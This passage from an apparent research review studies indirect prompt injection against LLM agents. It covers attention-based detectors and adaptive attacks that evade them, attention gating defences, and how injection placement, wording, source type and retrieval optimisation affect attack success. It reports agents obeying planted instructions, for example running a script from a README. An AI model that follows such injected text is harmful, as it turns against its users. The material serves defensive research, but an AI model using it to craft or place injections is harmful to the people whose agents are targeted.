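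Attackers may also design text to evade a detector they know about. Neither Hung and colleagues nor Kawasaki and Lee report testing Attention Tracker against such attacks. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* reports such a test for a detector that reads the residual stream at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an adaptive attack reduced the share of injections the detector caught from 100% to 48%, and the model still complied with the injected instructions. Even without an adaptive attacker, a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a browsing assistant. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms for every injection it caught.

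### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Attention Tracker detects successful attacks better than failed ones. Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals, including Attention Tracker, in successful and failed attacks on two newer models. Its AUROC for successful attacks was 0.949 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.887 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the highest of the five signals on both models. For failed attacks, its AUROC was 0.691 and 0.636, respectively.

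Of the attention that Qwen's selected heads gave to the task and the outside text, an average of 81% went to the outside text in successful attacks and 48% in failed ones. For Gemma, the figures were 77% and 52%. This difference may partly reconcile the result with the poor scores on AgentDojo, because Kawasaki and Lee did not separate attacks by outcome. However, Gupta and Tembey also used a single prompt with a clear boundary between the task and the outside text, and an agent's working context is much less tidy.

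The stronger variants that replaced some failed attacks could have inflated this difference between successful and failed attacks. They made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The difference was almost the same for both models, so the replacements alone probably don't explain it.

Gupta and Tembey also cite *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained separate attention probes to detect injections and to predict whether the model would obey them. The detection probe separated clean from injected inputs perfectly in all six models, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained for that purpose. An operator therefore needs one signal to block every suspicious page and another to predict whether the model will obey.

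### What a change in attention proves

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two 2019 experiments that showed why a large attention weight doesn't prove influence. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention was sometimes disastrous. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that such results don't fully rule out attention as an explanation, and that most of the early work used classifiers instead of models that write text.

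Causation could also run the other way. A head in a late layer computes its query from everything the earlier layers have added to the token's vector. If those layers represent the flower request as the task, later heads will attend to the flower sentence as a result, and their attention would predict compliance very well without causing it.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a case where attention to the requested topic had no effect on what the model wrote about. "Injected" here means that the researchers changed the model's internal state to make it write about a different topic. Attention to the requested topic rose to two or three times its normal level, but when the researchers blocked that attention, the model still wrote about the planted topic every time. In ordinary runs, the same block made the model lose the requested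 topic every time.

To establish a cause, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the behaviour changes. In *IterInject* (2026), blocking attention to the injected text in one group of layers of Qwen3.5-27B reversed nine of 28 successful attacks (32%), compared with four (14%) and three (11%) for two other groups. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that the first group plays a special role. Most attacks still succeeded despite the block, perhaps because the information reached the output through other layers.

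Changing attention in a single layer may miss most of the effect. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* reports that replacing the entire state at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B made the model resist in 90.5% of the runs where it had complied. Replacing only the attention output at that layer made it resist in 21.4%. Most of the relevant information had therefore reached the residual stream before layer 24, and attention in earlier layers may have put it there.

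Yu and colleagues tested which parts of the context matter by editing Qwen-2.5-7B's residual stream at different tokens in 96 agent runs, using a direction that separated successful from failed attacks. Editing the tokens of the injected text cut the attack success rate from 84.4% to 28.1%, and editing the last token before the agent's next action cut it to 31.3%. Editing a random token left it at 83.3%. The model's state at the injected text therefore affects what it does, but these edits don't show that attention created that state. The edits also didn't protect Llama-3.1-8B against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it.

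Results from related problems are mixed. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reproduced a substantial part of persuasion's effect on a model's answer by copying the attention patterns of a few heads from one run to another. Preventing those patterns from changing removed much of the effect. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), by contrast, broad measures of attention did not explain which jailbreaks worked. Switching off selected heads still reduced compliance, but smaller adjustments to the same heads had weak and inconsistent effects.

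### Gates on attention heads

The most direct evidence about injections comes from a defence. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, added learned gates that control how strongly each head reads from trusted and untrusted text. The application labels the text, so the model doesn't have to work out where it came from. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output normally count as trusted, and tool outputs as untrusted. If a head would give token *j* the weight $a_j$, the gated weight is

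$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{\sigma(g_j)\,a_j}{\sum_m \sigma(g_m)\,a_m}$$

where $\sigma(g_j)$ is a number between 0 and 1. It depends on the head and on the labels of both the token being updated and the token being read. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and the flower sentence. If the gate for trusted text is 1 and the gate for untrusted text is 0.1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.05. After rescaling, the request gets 91% of the attention and the flower sentence gets 9%.

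Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on examples in which the preferred answer followed the user and the rejected one followed an injection. In Llama-3.3-70B, they adjusted 46,080 numbers and left the model's 70 billion parameters unchanged. Any change in behaviour therefore comes from redistributing attention.

A sufficiently strong gate would stop a model from obeying a web page by stopping it from reading the page. To see whether the learned gates do more than that, Shilov and colleagues compared them with a version that reduced attention to untrusted text equally in every head. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo:

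| Treatment of untrusted text | User's tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | 59.6% | 1.1% |
| Every head at 24% of normal weight | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| Every head at 9% | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| Every head at 4% | 22.6% | below 0.4% |

The percentages in the first column are the weights before rescaling. Equal suppression reduced attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. With the learned gates, the agent was almost as useful as under the mildest suppression, and about a tenth as many attacks succeeded. Reading outside text and obeying it therefore seem to depend on partly different heads.

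Most gates shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority increased attention to it. The heads with these gates may help the model detect attacks. In a test where an agent had to summarise emails and point out any injected instructions, GPT-OSS-20B detected 11.0% of the injections with no gates active, 28.2% with only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, and 3.1% with all the gates active. A user of the defended model would therefore rarely learn that an attack had taken place.

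The gates also lowered the injected text's user score on a role probe. This fits the theory of role confusion, but the lower score may be a side effect of the change in attention rather than the reason the model resists the injection.

Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with SecAlign, a defence that retrains the model to prefer the user's instruction over an injected one. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B in three agent tests with fixed attacks. "Tasks" means the share of the user's tasks completed when there was no attack:

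| Test | Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | Attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WASP | Tasks | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| WASP | Attack success | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the gates reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half, probably because the test includes helpful instructions in outside content that an agent has to follow to succeed. The reduction varies by model, since on GPT-OSS-20B the gates and SecAlign did about equally well on this test.

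The gates did little harm on ordinary question-answering tests. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 67.2% with the gates and 68.3% without them on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. SecAlign lowered the score to 59.4%. But all the text in those tests was trusted, so the gates had almost nothing to suppress. The agent tests are a better measure of how much the gates hurt performance.

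Adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones, but the gates still helped. In tests on 100 attack goals, the strongest attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 97% of the time without a defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The attack adapted to the gated GPT-OSS-20B was weaker than one adapted to another model, which suggests that the adaptation worked poorly and that a better attacker might exceed 10%. An attacker with full access to GPT-OSS-20B could still succeed 50% of the time against the gates, although doing so took about three times as much computation as against the other versions.

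These experiments show that redistributing attention can make a model resist injections while still using outside text, but they don't prove that ordinary attacks succeed through the distraction effect. The gates act on every token in every layer, whereas Hung and colleagues measured a few heads at the last token. A closer test would copy those heads' attention pattern from a failed attack into a successful one, as *How LLMs Are Persuaded* did for persuasion.

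### Separating position from content

The distraction effect could result from the position of the injected text rather than its content. When Hung and colleagues selected attention heads, they always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, close to the token from which they measured attention. Some of the selected heads may attend more to late text, regardless of its content. The check on data length addresses only part of this problem, because it doesn't compare an injection with a harmless sentence in the same position.

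Kawasaki and Lee's email tests come closer to such a comparison. They asked a language model to remove the injection from each email and leave the rest unchanged, so the two versions of each email share the same surrounding text. But removing the injection also shortens the email and moves the remaining text, so the versions still differ in length and position as well as content.

Yu and colleagues controlled for position more carefully, but they studied the residual stream rather than attention. They wrote requests in which the same command was either an instruction to follow or part of a note to summarise. A probe on Qwen-2.5-7B distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.924, even when the link between quotation marks and the command's role was reversed from training. A classifier that saw only length, position, punctuation and formatting scored 0.508, close to chance. The model therefore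 represents whether a command is an instruction or data in a way that position and format don't explain, but the test doesn't show how this representation affects attention.

*Instruction Anchor* (2026) shows how researchers could separate the effects of position and content on attention. It studies models that receive conflicting information from different media, such as text and images, and have to follow an instruction about which to use. The researchers swapped the order of the words that named the medium and the words that specified the answer's format, then blocked attention to each group. Blocking attention to the medium words did serious damage in either order, while blocking attention to the format words had little effect, so content mattered more than position.

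None of these studies applies that design to injected text. An experiment could put either the flower sentence or a harmless sentence of the same length at the start or the end of the tomato article, and measure both the focus score and the model's answer. If the harmless sentence at the end drew as much attention away from the request as the flower sentence did, the cause would be position. It would be content if only the flower sentence had this effect, wherever it stood. Some heads might also respond to position and others to content, a difference that a single average like the focus score would hide.

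## How much placement changes the success of an injection

The fourth premise is that placement and wording both affect whether an injection succeeds. To test placement on its own, researchers move an injection without changing its wording. Their results seem to conflict. One study found that injections never succeeded when placed in the fourth tool result or later, while another found that the order in which an agent read its sources made little difference. Much of the conflict arises because researchers use "position" to mean four different things.

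Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a vegetable bed. The agent reads the tomato article, then a seed shop's catalogue, then the user's calendar, and one of them contains the flower sentence. The sentence's position could mean any of these:

- the step in the task, which is whether the agent reads the sentence in its first tool result or its third
- the order in the context, which is where the sentence stands among everything the model has read when it chooses its next action
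- the place within a document, such as the start, middle or end of the article
- the kind of source, such as an article, a catalogue or a calendar

A new tool result goes at the end of the context, so the flower sentence is among the most recent text when the agent first reads it, whether at the first step or the third. A later step instead changes how much text comes before the sentence and how much of the task is left.

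### The same text on 36 surfaces

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest test. They needed tasks in which an agent would pass through many sources in one run, so they lengthened tasks from existing benchmarks, mostly by joining several short ones together. This gave them three testbeds:

| Testbed | User tasks | Surfaces | Attacker's goals | Examples of surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 19 | 7 | README file, to-do file, source code, data files |
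| Tool use | 10 | 13 | 12 | Web pages, reviews, emails, calendar entries |
| Workflow | 10 | 4 | 5 | GitHub code reviews, Slack messages, Confluence wiki pages, Jira tickets |

Each coding task combined two to five programming jobs, and each tool-use task combined six to eight jobs from AgentDojo. The attacker's goals ranged from listing the files on a computer to transferring money. In each run, the researchers put one injection at the start, middle or end of one surface. The wording around the goal was always the same.

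Scripts checked whether the attack had succeeded, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers chose surfaces that the agent was likely to open. In the coding testbed, for example, they kept only files that an agent had opened in all three of its trial runs without an attack. They counted only the runs in which the injected text appeared word for word in what the agent had retrieved. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below therefore measure how often agents complied with an injection they had retrieved.

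### Kinds of source

In the coding testbed, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the injected text 2.6 times as often in the README and to-do files as in code or data files. These are its success rates by goal:

| Source | List all files | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Other four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0–4% |
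| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0–5% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0–10% |

With every goal weighted equally, injections against GPT-5.4 succeeded an average of about 22% of the time when placed in the two documentation files and 8% when placed in code and data files. Almost all of that gap comes from two goals, listing files and adding insecure code. Across the other five, the average was about 2% in documentation and 3% in code and data files. One of those five, a function that would favour some scholarship applicants because of their minority group, succeeded in 10% of runs from code files and never from the README.

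Guo and colleagues call such differences the trust region effect. Trust is a plausible explanation of the coding results, since users often want an agent to follow a README file.

However, the design of the tasks may have strengthened the effect. Each of the joined coding tasks began by asking the agent to look over the project, including any documentation it came across. This request pointed the agent towards the README file, which it probably read before most of the code and data. The difference between documentation and data files may partly reflect the user's request or when the agent read each file.

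The same study also put the text in two places that normally carry instructions, the end of the user's message and the description of a tool. For four of the seven goals, GPT-5.4 followed it there in 97 to 100% of runs. So even text in a README file has much less influence than text in the places meant for instructions.

The tool-use results are harder to explain by trust. In every group of goals, GPT-4o followed injections in web pages and reviews most often, at rates of 55 to 64%, compared with 19 to 36% for emails. Yet an agent has no more reason to take instructions from a public web page or a stranger's review than from an email.

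The explanation may be how much of the tool result the attacker controls. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 92% of the time in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, where the injections were in web pages, and suggested that this was because the attacker controlled a large share of what the tools returned. Guo and colleagues checked for a related effect in 15 files from the coding testbed. Longer files had slightly lower success rates, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.34) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). They tested GPT-5.4 on code repositories, so their result doesn't rule out the explanation for GPT-4o and web pages.

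In the workflow testbed, GPT-5.4 rarely complied with injections. It complied most often when told to spread a phishing notice, doing so 23% of the time when the injection was in GitHub, 17% in Slack, 9% in Confluence and 0% in Jira.

### Differences between agents

Agents differed in where they were most susceptible to injections. In tool use, GPT-4o was most susceptible to those in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most susceptible to those in shared documents and calendar entries. In coding, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6 all complied more often with injections in documentation than with those in code or data. Gemini also had high compliance rates for documentation, but it opened those files so rarely that the rates are unstable.

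The agents differed even more in how often they complied at all. These are the average success rates across surfaces:

| Agent's model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
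| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

The Claude models used different agent software from the others in the coding and workflow testbeds, so the rows compare whole agents and not just models. The choice of agent mattered more than placement. Three of the eight agents almost never complied with the injection in any testbed, so placement could make little difference to them.

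Those low rates apply to one fixed wording, which closely resembles an attack that AgentDojo published in 2024 and that newer models may have memorised. With a more effective wording, placement might matter for them too, and the ranking of surfaces might change. That ranking is also hard to predict, since a language model asked to choose placements did not reliably beat a fixed list.

### Sections of a page

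A single web page can also contain several kinds of source. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents on working copies of six popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button that took it to another site. Across six models and 3,780 runs, 25% of the attacks succeeded.

Most of the benchmark used one injection location per site, but on a copy of LinkedIn the researchers compared four: a random post in the feed, a post by the person the user had asked about, the "About" section of that person's profile, and the recommendations on the profile. They tested three open models with two versions of the user's request, one that asked the agent to check the profile and one that told it to look in the "About" section.

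Injections in the "About" section succeeded most often, 52% of the time with the general request and 59% with the specific one, compared with 4% and 1% for random posts. These percentages are doubtful, because the study's separate "About" section rates for the three models are 16 to 30%, and a combined rate can't be higher than the highest of them. The ranking is more dependable, since the "About" section came first in five of the six combinations of model and request.

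Agents could produce this ranking without trusting profiles more than posts. In one task, the user asked where a candidate was allowed to work and said that candidates stated this on their profiles. This gave the agent a reason to study the profile closely, whereas a random post was irrelevant to the question. Korgul and colleagues also counted every run, whether or not the agent had read the injected text. When the user named the "About" section, injections in the other three places succeeded less often, as expected if agents spent less time there. The experiment shows that placement on a web page matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of delivery from that of relevance to the task.

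### Start, middle and end

Moving the text within one document is a cleaner comparison, because the source stays the same. Guo and colleagues report these success rates:

| Testbed and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

Injections placed at the end had the highest success rate in all three testbeds, but the advantage was large only in tool use, at 11.7 points over the start. In coding, it was 0.4 points. The tool-use and coding results came from different models as well as different kinds of task, so either could explain the gap. Comparing GPT-5.4 across the two testbeds wouldn't help, because it complied in only 0.3% of tool-use runs.

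In the tool-use figures, GPT-4o complied most often with text at the end, and about as often with text at the start as with text in the middle. This is a recency effect without a primacy effect, unlike the U shape that researchers found for facts in long contexts. Guo and colleagues suggest that text at the end has more influence because it is closer to the point where the agent chooses its next action.

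Debenedetti and colleagues had already reported in 2024, using AgentDojo, that injections near the end of a tool result worked best on GPT-4o, with average success of up to 70%. This evidence is only partly independent, since Guo and colleagues built their tool-use testbed from AgentDojo and also ran it on GPT-4o. AgentDojo's injection points are also fixed in advance, so the later ones may be in different kinds of text from the earlier ones. For single long documents, *LongPIBench* found that injections in the middle and at the end both succeeded more often than those at the front, most clearly in email summaries and code reviews.

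*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied where injections appeared among the fields of a tool result, rather than the lines of a document. A product listing, for example, might return a description, a seller's note and a customer's comment. The researchers used language models to build 28 simulated applications with 87 long tasks, then put injections in the last field that an attacker could edit, the second-last, or a random one. With the same attack strategy, injections in later fields succeeded more often. However, a field that tends to come last, such as a comment, may also differ in content from one that comes first.

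In another test, Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned structured formats such as JSON, which label each field. They think the labels help the model identify where the data begins and ends. A web page usually reaches the model as prose and a database record as labelled fields, so some of what looks like trust in a kind of source could be an effect of format.

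### Steps in the task

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports the steepest decline in success with position. (A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools.) Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a file, each with a planned sequence of three tools. He ran each task five times with GPT-4o-mini, placing the injection in the result of a different tool call each time, from the first to the fifth. The success rates, in that order, were 60%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%.

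Rashidi also recorded whether the agent had gone far enough to reach the injected text, which allows delivery and compliance to be separated. Each row covers 20 runs:

| Tool result with the injection | Not reached | Reached but not followed | Followed | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% (4 of 7) |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% (2 of 7) |
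| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% (0 of 1) |

When the injection was in the second result or later, the agent usually finished before reaching it. In one task, the user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week. The agent found the answer in the calendar at the first step, so it never looked up the contacts, which contained the injection. No task's planned sequence included the fourth or fifth position, so an agent could reach them only by making extra calls.

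Almost all of the fall from 60% to 20% came from agents stopping early. If compliance had stayed at 67% for the second result, the equation from the first section would give a success rate of 0.35 × 0.67, or about 23%, which is close to the 20% that Rashidi observed. A limit on the number of steps did not cause the early stopping, because limits of three, five and seven steps gave nearly the same results.

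Compliance also fell from 67% for the first result to 29% for the third, but the second figure comes from only seven runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.18, so the difference could well be chance. In one of the two successes from the third tool, the agent had called that tool first, so it didn't encounter the text late. Rashidi judged whether an agent had reached the text by comparing the number of tools it had called with the planned position, which gives the wrong answer when an agent calls tools out of order.

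Rashidi suggests that an agent may resist later injections because it has already read ordinary results that establish what the task is about. He also lists other explanations, including that tasks that reach a third step differ from those that end after one. The four file tasks are a partial check, because the agent normally had to search for a file before opening it. The attack succeeded in two of the four when the injection was in the first result and in three when it was in the second. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, but there was no sign of a decline when the task required the second step.

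Because 12 of the 18 successful injections came from the first tool result, Rashidi proposes that developers save money by checking only that result, or the first two for tasks that read files. But the first result's share of successes depends on how many steps the tasks need. Each tool-use task in Guo and colleagues' study combined at least six jobs, so an agent had to read many results after the first.

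Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection at any step. But when the injection was in the first tool result, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the injection. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't comply. Its score of 0% therefore reflects both resistance and runs in which it answered without using tools.

### The order in which an agent reads its sources

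To test whether reading order affects compliance, researchers must ensure that the agent reads every source and that each source appears at each point in the reading order equally often. Guo and colleagues did this with one workflow task that used GitHub, Slack, Confluence and Jira. They wrote the user's request in 24 versions, one for each possible order of the four, and tested each version with every combination of four injection surfaces, five injection goals and three places within the surface, for a total of 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4.

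| Injected source read | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

The rate didn't fall steadily, and the differences are small enough to be chance. In the same runs, the rate varied somewhat more by type of source, with 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira, but even the intervals for Slack and Jira barely overlap. The test is evidence against a collapse like the one Rashidi reported, at least over four steps, but it had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect. It also covers only one task and one model.

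Mou and colleagues did find that injections succeeded consistently more often when the agent encountered them earlier in a task. They placed injections at the earliest point where the agent would read them, the second-earliest, or a random one. Their tasks averaged about 16 steps, so the random points could come much later than any in Guo and colleagues' test.

An early encounter could help an attack in several ways without making the model more likely to follow injected instructions. An agent that reads the injection early has more steps left to carry it out, and the injection stays in the context while the agent works. An agent is also more likely to reach an early point than a late one. Mou and colleagues selected points that agents had reached in runs without an attack, but an agent can take a different path once the environment contains an injection. Finally, moving an injection to an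 earlier point usually puts it in a different source. Guo and colleagues avoided these last two problems by rotating the sources and counting only runs in which the agent had read the injection.

The length of the request had a clearer effect on compliance than reading order did. When Guo and colleagues gave a coding agent one programming job, it complied with the injection in 23.8% of runs. The rate was 12.2% with two or three jobs and 10.7% with four or five. Injections in documentation remained more effective than those in code and data at every length. A longer request may compete more strongly with the injection because it leaves more legitimate work to do, but the groups also contained different tasks.

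### Retrieval, delivery and trust

These results support the fourth premise for placement, but only some of them bear on the competition inside the model that the first two premises describe. The clearest case is moving the flower sentence from the start of the tomato article to the end, which changes the text around it and its distance from the model's next output, but not its source, role tag or wording. GPT-4o's preference for the end could therefore be a recency effect in internal retrieval. That preference is not evidence for the positional mechanism, which depends on an item's order in a list.

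None of these experiments isolates the effect of document order on internal retrieval. Researchers would need to load the same documents together and shuffle them, as they did in the 20-document tests of factual questions. Agents usually collect their sources one at a time, so changing the reading order changes both each source's position in the context and what the agent already knows and has left to do when it reads that source.

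The step at which an injection appears in the task mainly affects whether the model reads it at all. An injection in the third tool result can't influence the model if the agent stops after the first, which happened in most of Rashidi's runs. This protection disappears whenever the user's request requires reading the later source.

How easily the model finds the text does not, on its own, explain the differences between kinds of source well. In the tests with invented biographies, a fact was easier to retrieve from unrelated essays than from other biographies. By the same reasoning, a command should be easier to pick out in a table of temperatures than in a README file that already contains instructions, but GPT-5.4 followed it less often in data files. This suggests that the difference arises when the model decides whether to act on the text, a step that following an instruction involves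 and retrieving a fact does not.

That step could be called trust, but nobody has measured it directly in these experiments. Guo and colleagues say that they infer it from behaviour and that explaining it would require studying the agents' internal representations. Relevance to the user's request could produce some of the same results, as could an injected command's resemblance to the instructions normally found in a README file.

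A failed attack doesn't always show whether the model found the injection. Among tool-use runs in which GPT-4o read the injection and the attack failed, the agent ignored the text in 81.3% and refused it in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused it in 33.2%. An agent that ignores an instruction may never have selected it from the context, or may have silently dismissed it as data. A refusal shows that the model found the text and recognised it as a request. For agents that often refuse, a more prominent position could make an injection easier to reject as well as easier to find.

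## Whether an attacker can choose placement and wording in practice

The fifth premise is that an attacker can control both placement and wording and can predict their effect. Experiments on a coding agent suggest that the effect of placement depends on the wording, which would make prediction harder because a place that helps one injection may not help another.

### How position and wording interact

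In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in the README files of ten open-source projects, each in a different programming language. The instruction was to run a harmless script that the researchers had added to the project. They then asked a coding agent running on gpt-oss-120b to explain what each project did and how it was organised. They counted an attack as successful only if the script's output showed that it had run.

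The instruction stood near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of the file. It was either plain text or came with text resembling the model's own chat format. The agent opened the file in about 75 to 86% of runs in every condition, so delivery varied little. These are the shares of those runs in which the agent went on to run the script:

| Wording | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
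| Plain instruction | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| With text resembling the chat format | 6% | 7% | 20% |

Moving the instruction from the beginning to the end cut compliance by three quarters for the plain instruction and more than tripled it for the other wording. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. Averaging over the two wordings would hide it. Average compliance is 7% at the beginning and 11% at the end, so the end looks like the better place, even though the plain instruction did worst there.

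Day and colleagues think that by the end of a README, the agent has read so much documentation that it treats a plain sentence as more documentation. They think the model mistakes the chat-like text for a system message, and they report that its written reasoning referred to "system instructions". The software had converted the imitation role tags in the planted text into ordinary tokens, so the result looks like role confusion rather than a failure to filter out real tags.

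The reversal also resembles a result that Laddha and colleagues found with harmless instructions. The earlier instruction lost much of its advantage when a message boundary separated it from the later one. Text that only looks like the start of a new message might have a similar effect, but Day and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Day and colleagues' results come from one model, one agent program and one requested action. The agent also may not read all of a file it opens, because its reading tool returns 200 lines at a time by default. They say the agent generally saw the top and the end of long files, but it may not always have seen the middle.

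A larger problem is that the rates differ widely within the study. In a separate test on 100 projects, again with the instruction at the beginning of the README, the agent complied in 31 to 48% of the runs in which it opened the file, compared with 6 or 8% in the table. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The reversal is therefore more believable than any single percentage, but it still needs to be replicated on another model. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, which used a different fixed wording, GPT-5.4 complied about equally often whether the instruction was at the start or the end of a file.

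### What the attacker does not choose

The test on 100 projects kept the injection the same and measured how much the rest of the project matters. A Claude model scored each project for modularity, meaning how far its logic is spread over many interacting parts. The agent ran the script in 44.0% of runs in the least modular group and 26.5% in the most modular group. It opened the README slightly less often in modular projects, but most of the difference was in compliance, which fell from 47.6% to 30.6%.

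Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a protection, but their evidence is only a correlation. The projects also differed in other ways, including programming language, with attack success ranging from 22% in Java projects to 50% in Ruby projects. Nobody reorganised a project and tested it again.

Many coding agents automatically load an instruction file from the project. When the researchers added a security rule to this file against running scripts found in the repository, the attack success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%, with 1,000 runs in each condition. In 17% of runs, the agent cited the rule before declining. Giving the project a folder name that announced a prompt injection test lowered the rate by only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

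An outside contributor can propose a change to a README but usually can't restructure a project or remove its security rules. The owner of a malicious repository can do both. Even if the two attackers wrote the same sentence in the same place, their chances of success could differ, and the contributor might not know why.

Day and colleagues also planted the instruction in source files at different folder depths. It succeeded in 38% of runs when the file was two levels below the project's main folder, 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four. Among runs in which the agent opened the file, compliance stayed near 40% down to the third level, so the drop from the second level to the third came mainly from the agent opening deeper files less often. At the fourth level, compliance fell as well.

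### Predicting the best surface

An attacker who can't experiment on the target has to guess which source the agent is most likely to obey. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of guessing. The simpler one used a fixed ranking of sources, based on how often injections in them had succeeded in earlier tasks. The other used GPT-5.4 to analyze each new task and choose placements for it. The wording stayed the same, and neither method received feedback between attempts.

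In the tool-use tests, the ranking had a success rate of 0.53 with one attempt, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did better in the workflow tests for some numbers of attempts, and the two were about equal in the coding tests. Studying the task therefore gave no reliable advantage over knowing what had worked before.

Past results helped an attacker choose a surface more when the attacker's goals were familiar than when they were new. Against GPT-4o, moving a fixed text from a random surface to the highest-ranked one raised its success rate from 38.8% to 77.1% when the user's tasks were new but the attacker's goals were familiar. When the goals were new, the rate rose only from 25.6% to 34.7%. The first test set had 24 cases and the second had 30, so the smaller gain amounts to about three cases. The contrast is still plausible, because the advantage of documentation over other files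 with GPT-5.4 also depended on the goal.

Ranking the surfaces also requires test data, which Guo and colleagues had because they had already tested GPT-4o on them. An outsider may not know which model an assistant uses, and a ranking from one model could mislead on another, since GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro were most susceptible on different surfaces.

Optimising both placement and wording raised success against GPT-4o, though the simple ranking often did as well. Against the stronger GPT-5.4, the optimised attack succeeded in a third of 30 cases, while three standard texts never succeeded in the same places, so the gain came from the wording. A low success rate with a standard text is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist a different one, and a good position helps an attacker little if the model ignores the text placed there.

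### Getting the text into the context

When an assistant searches for its material, the model reads planted text only if it ranks high enough in the search results. In the tests by Chang and colleagues mentioned in the first section, ordinary injected text never reached the top five. The researchers used 11 collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, took 100 queries from each, and planted one text per query.

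Text built for retrieval almost always ranked in the top five in most collections. In the two harder collections that the paper singles out, it usually did so in more than 80% of searches. Collection size made no visible difference, but the quality of the genuine documents did, because planted text has to displace the fifth-best of them. In one collection of web passages, that document's similarity to the query averaged 0.75 (out of a maximum of 1) when the planted text reached the top five and up to 0.82 when it didn't. Having many good matches therefore gives a search some protection, although many similar passages make it harder for the model itself to find the right one.

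Planted text of this kind is built for a particular query and search model. Rewording the query usually lowered retrieval by less than 10%, so an attacker would not need to know the user's exact words. Changing the search model could lower it much more. In one pairing, text built for a small open model was retrieved in only 10% of searches with OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker probably needs to know something about the search system or make a good guess.

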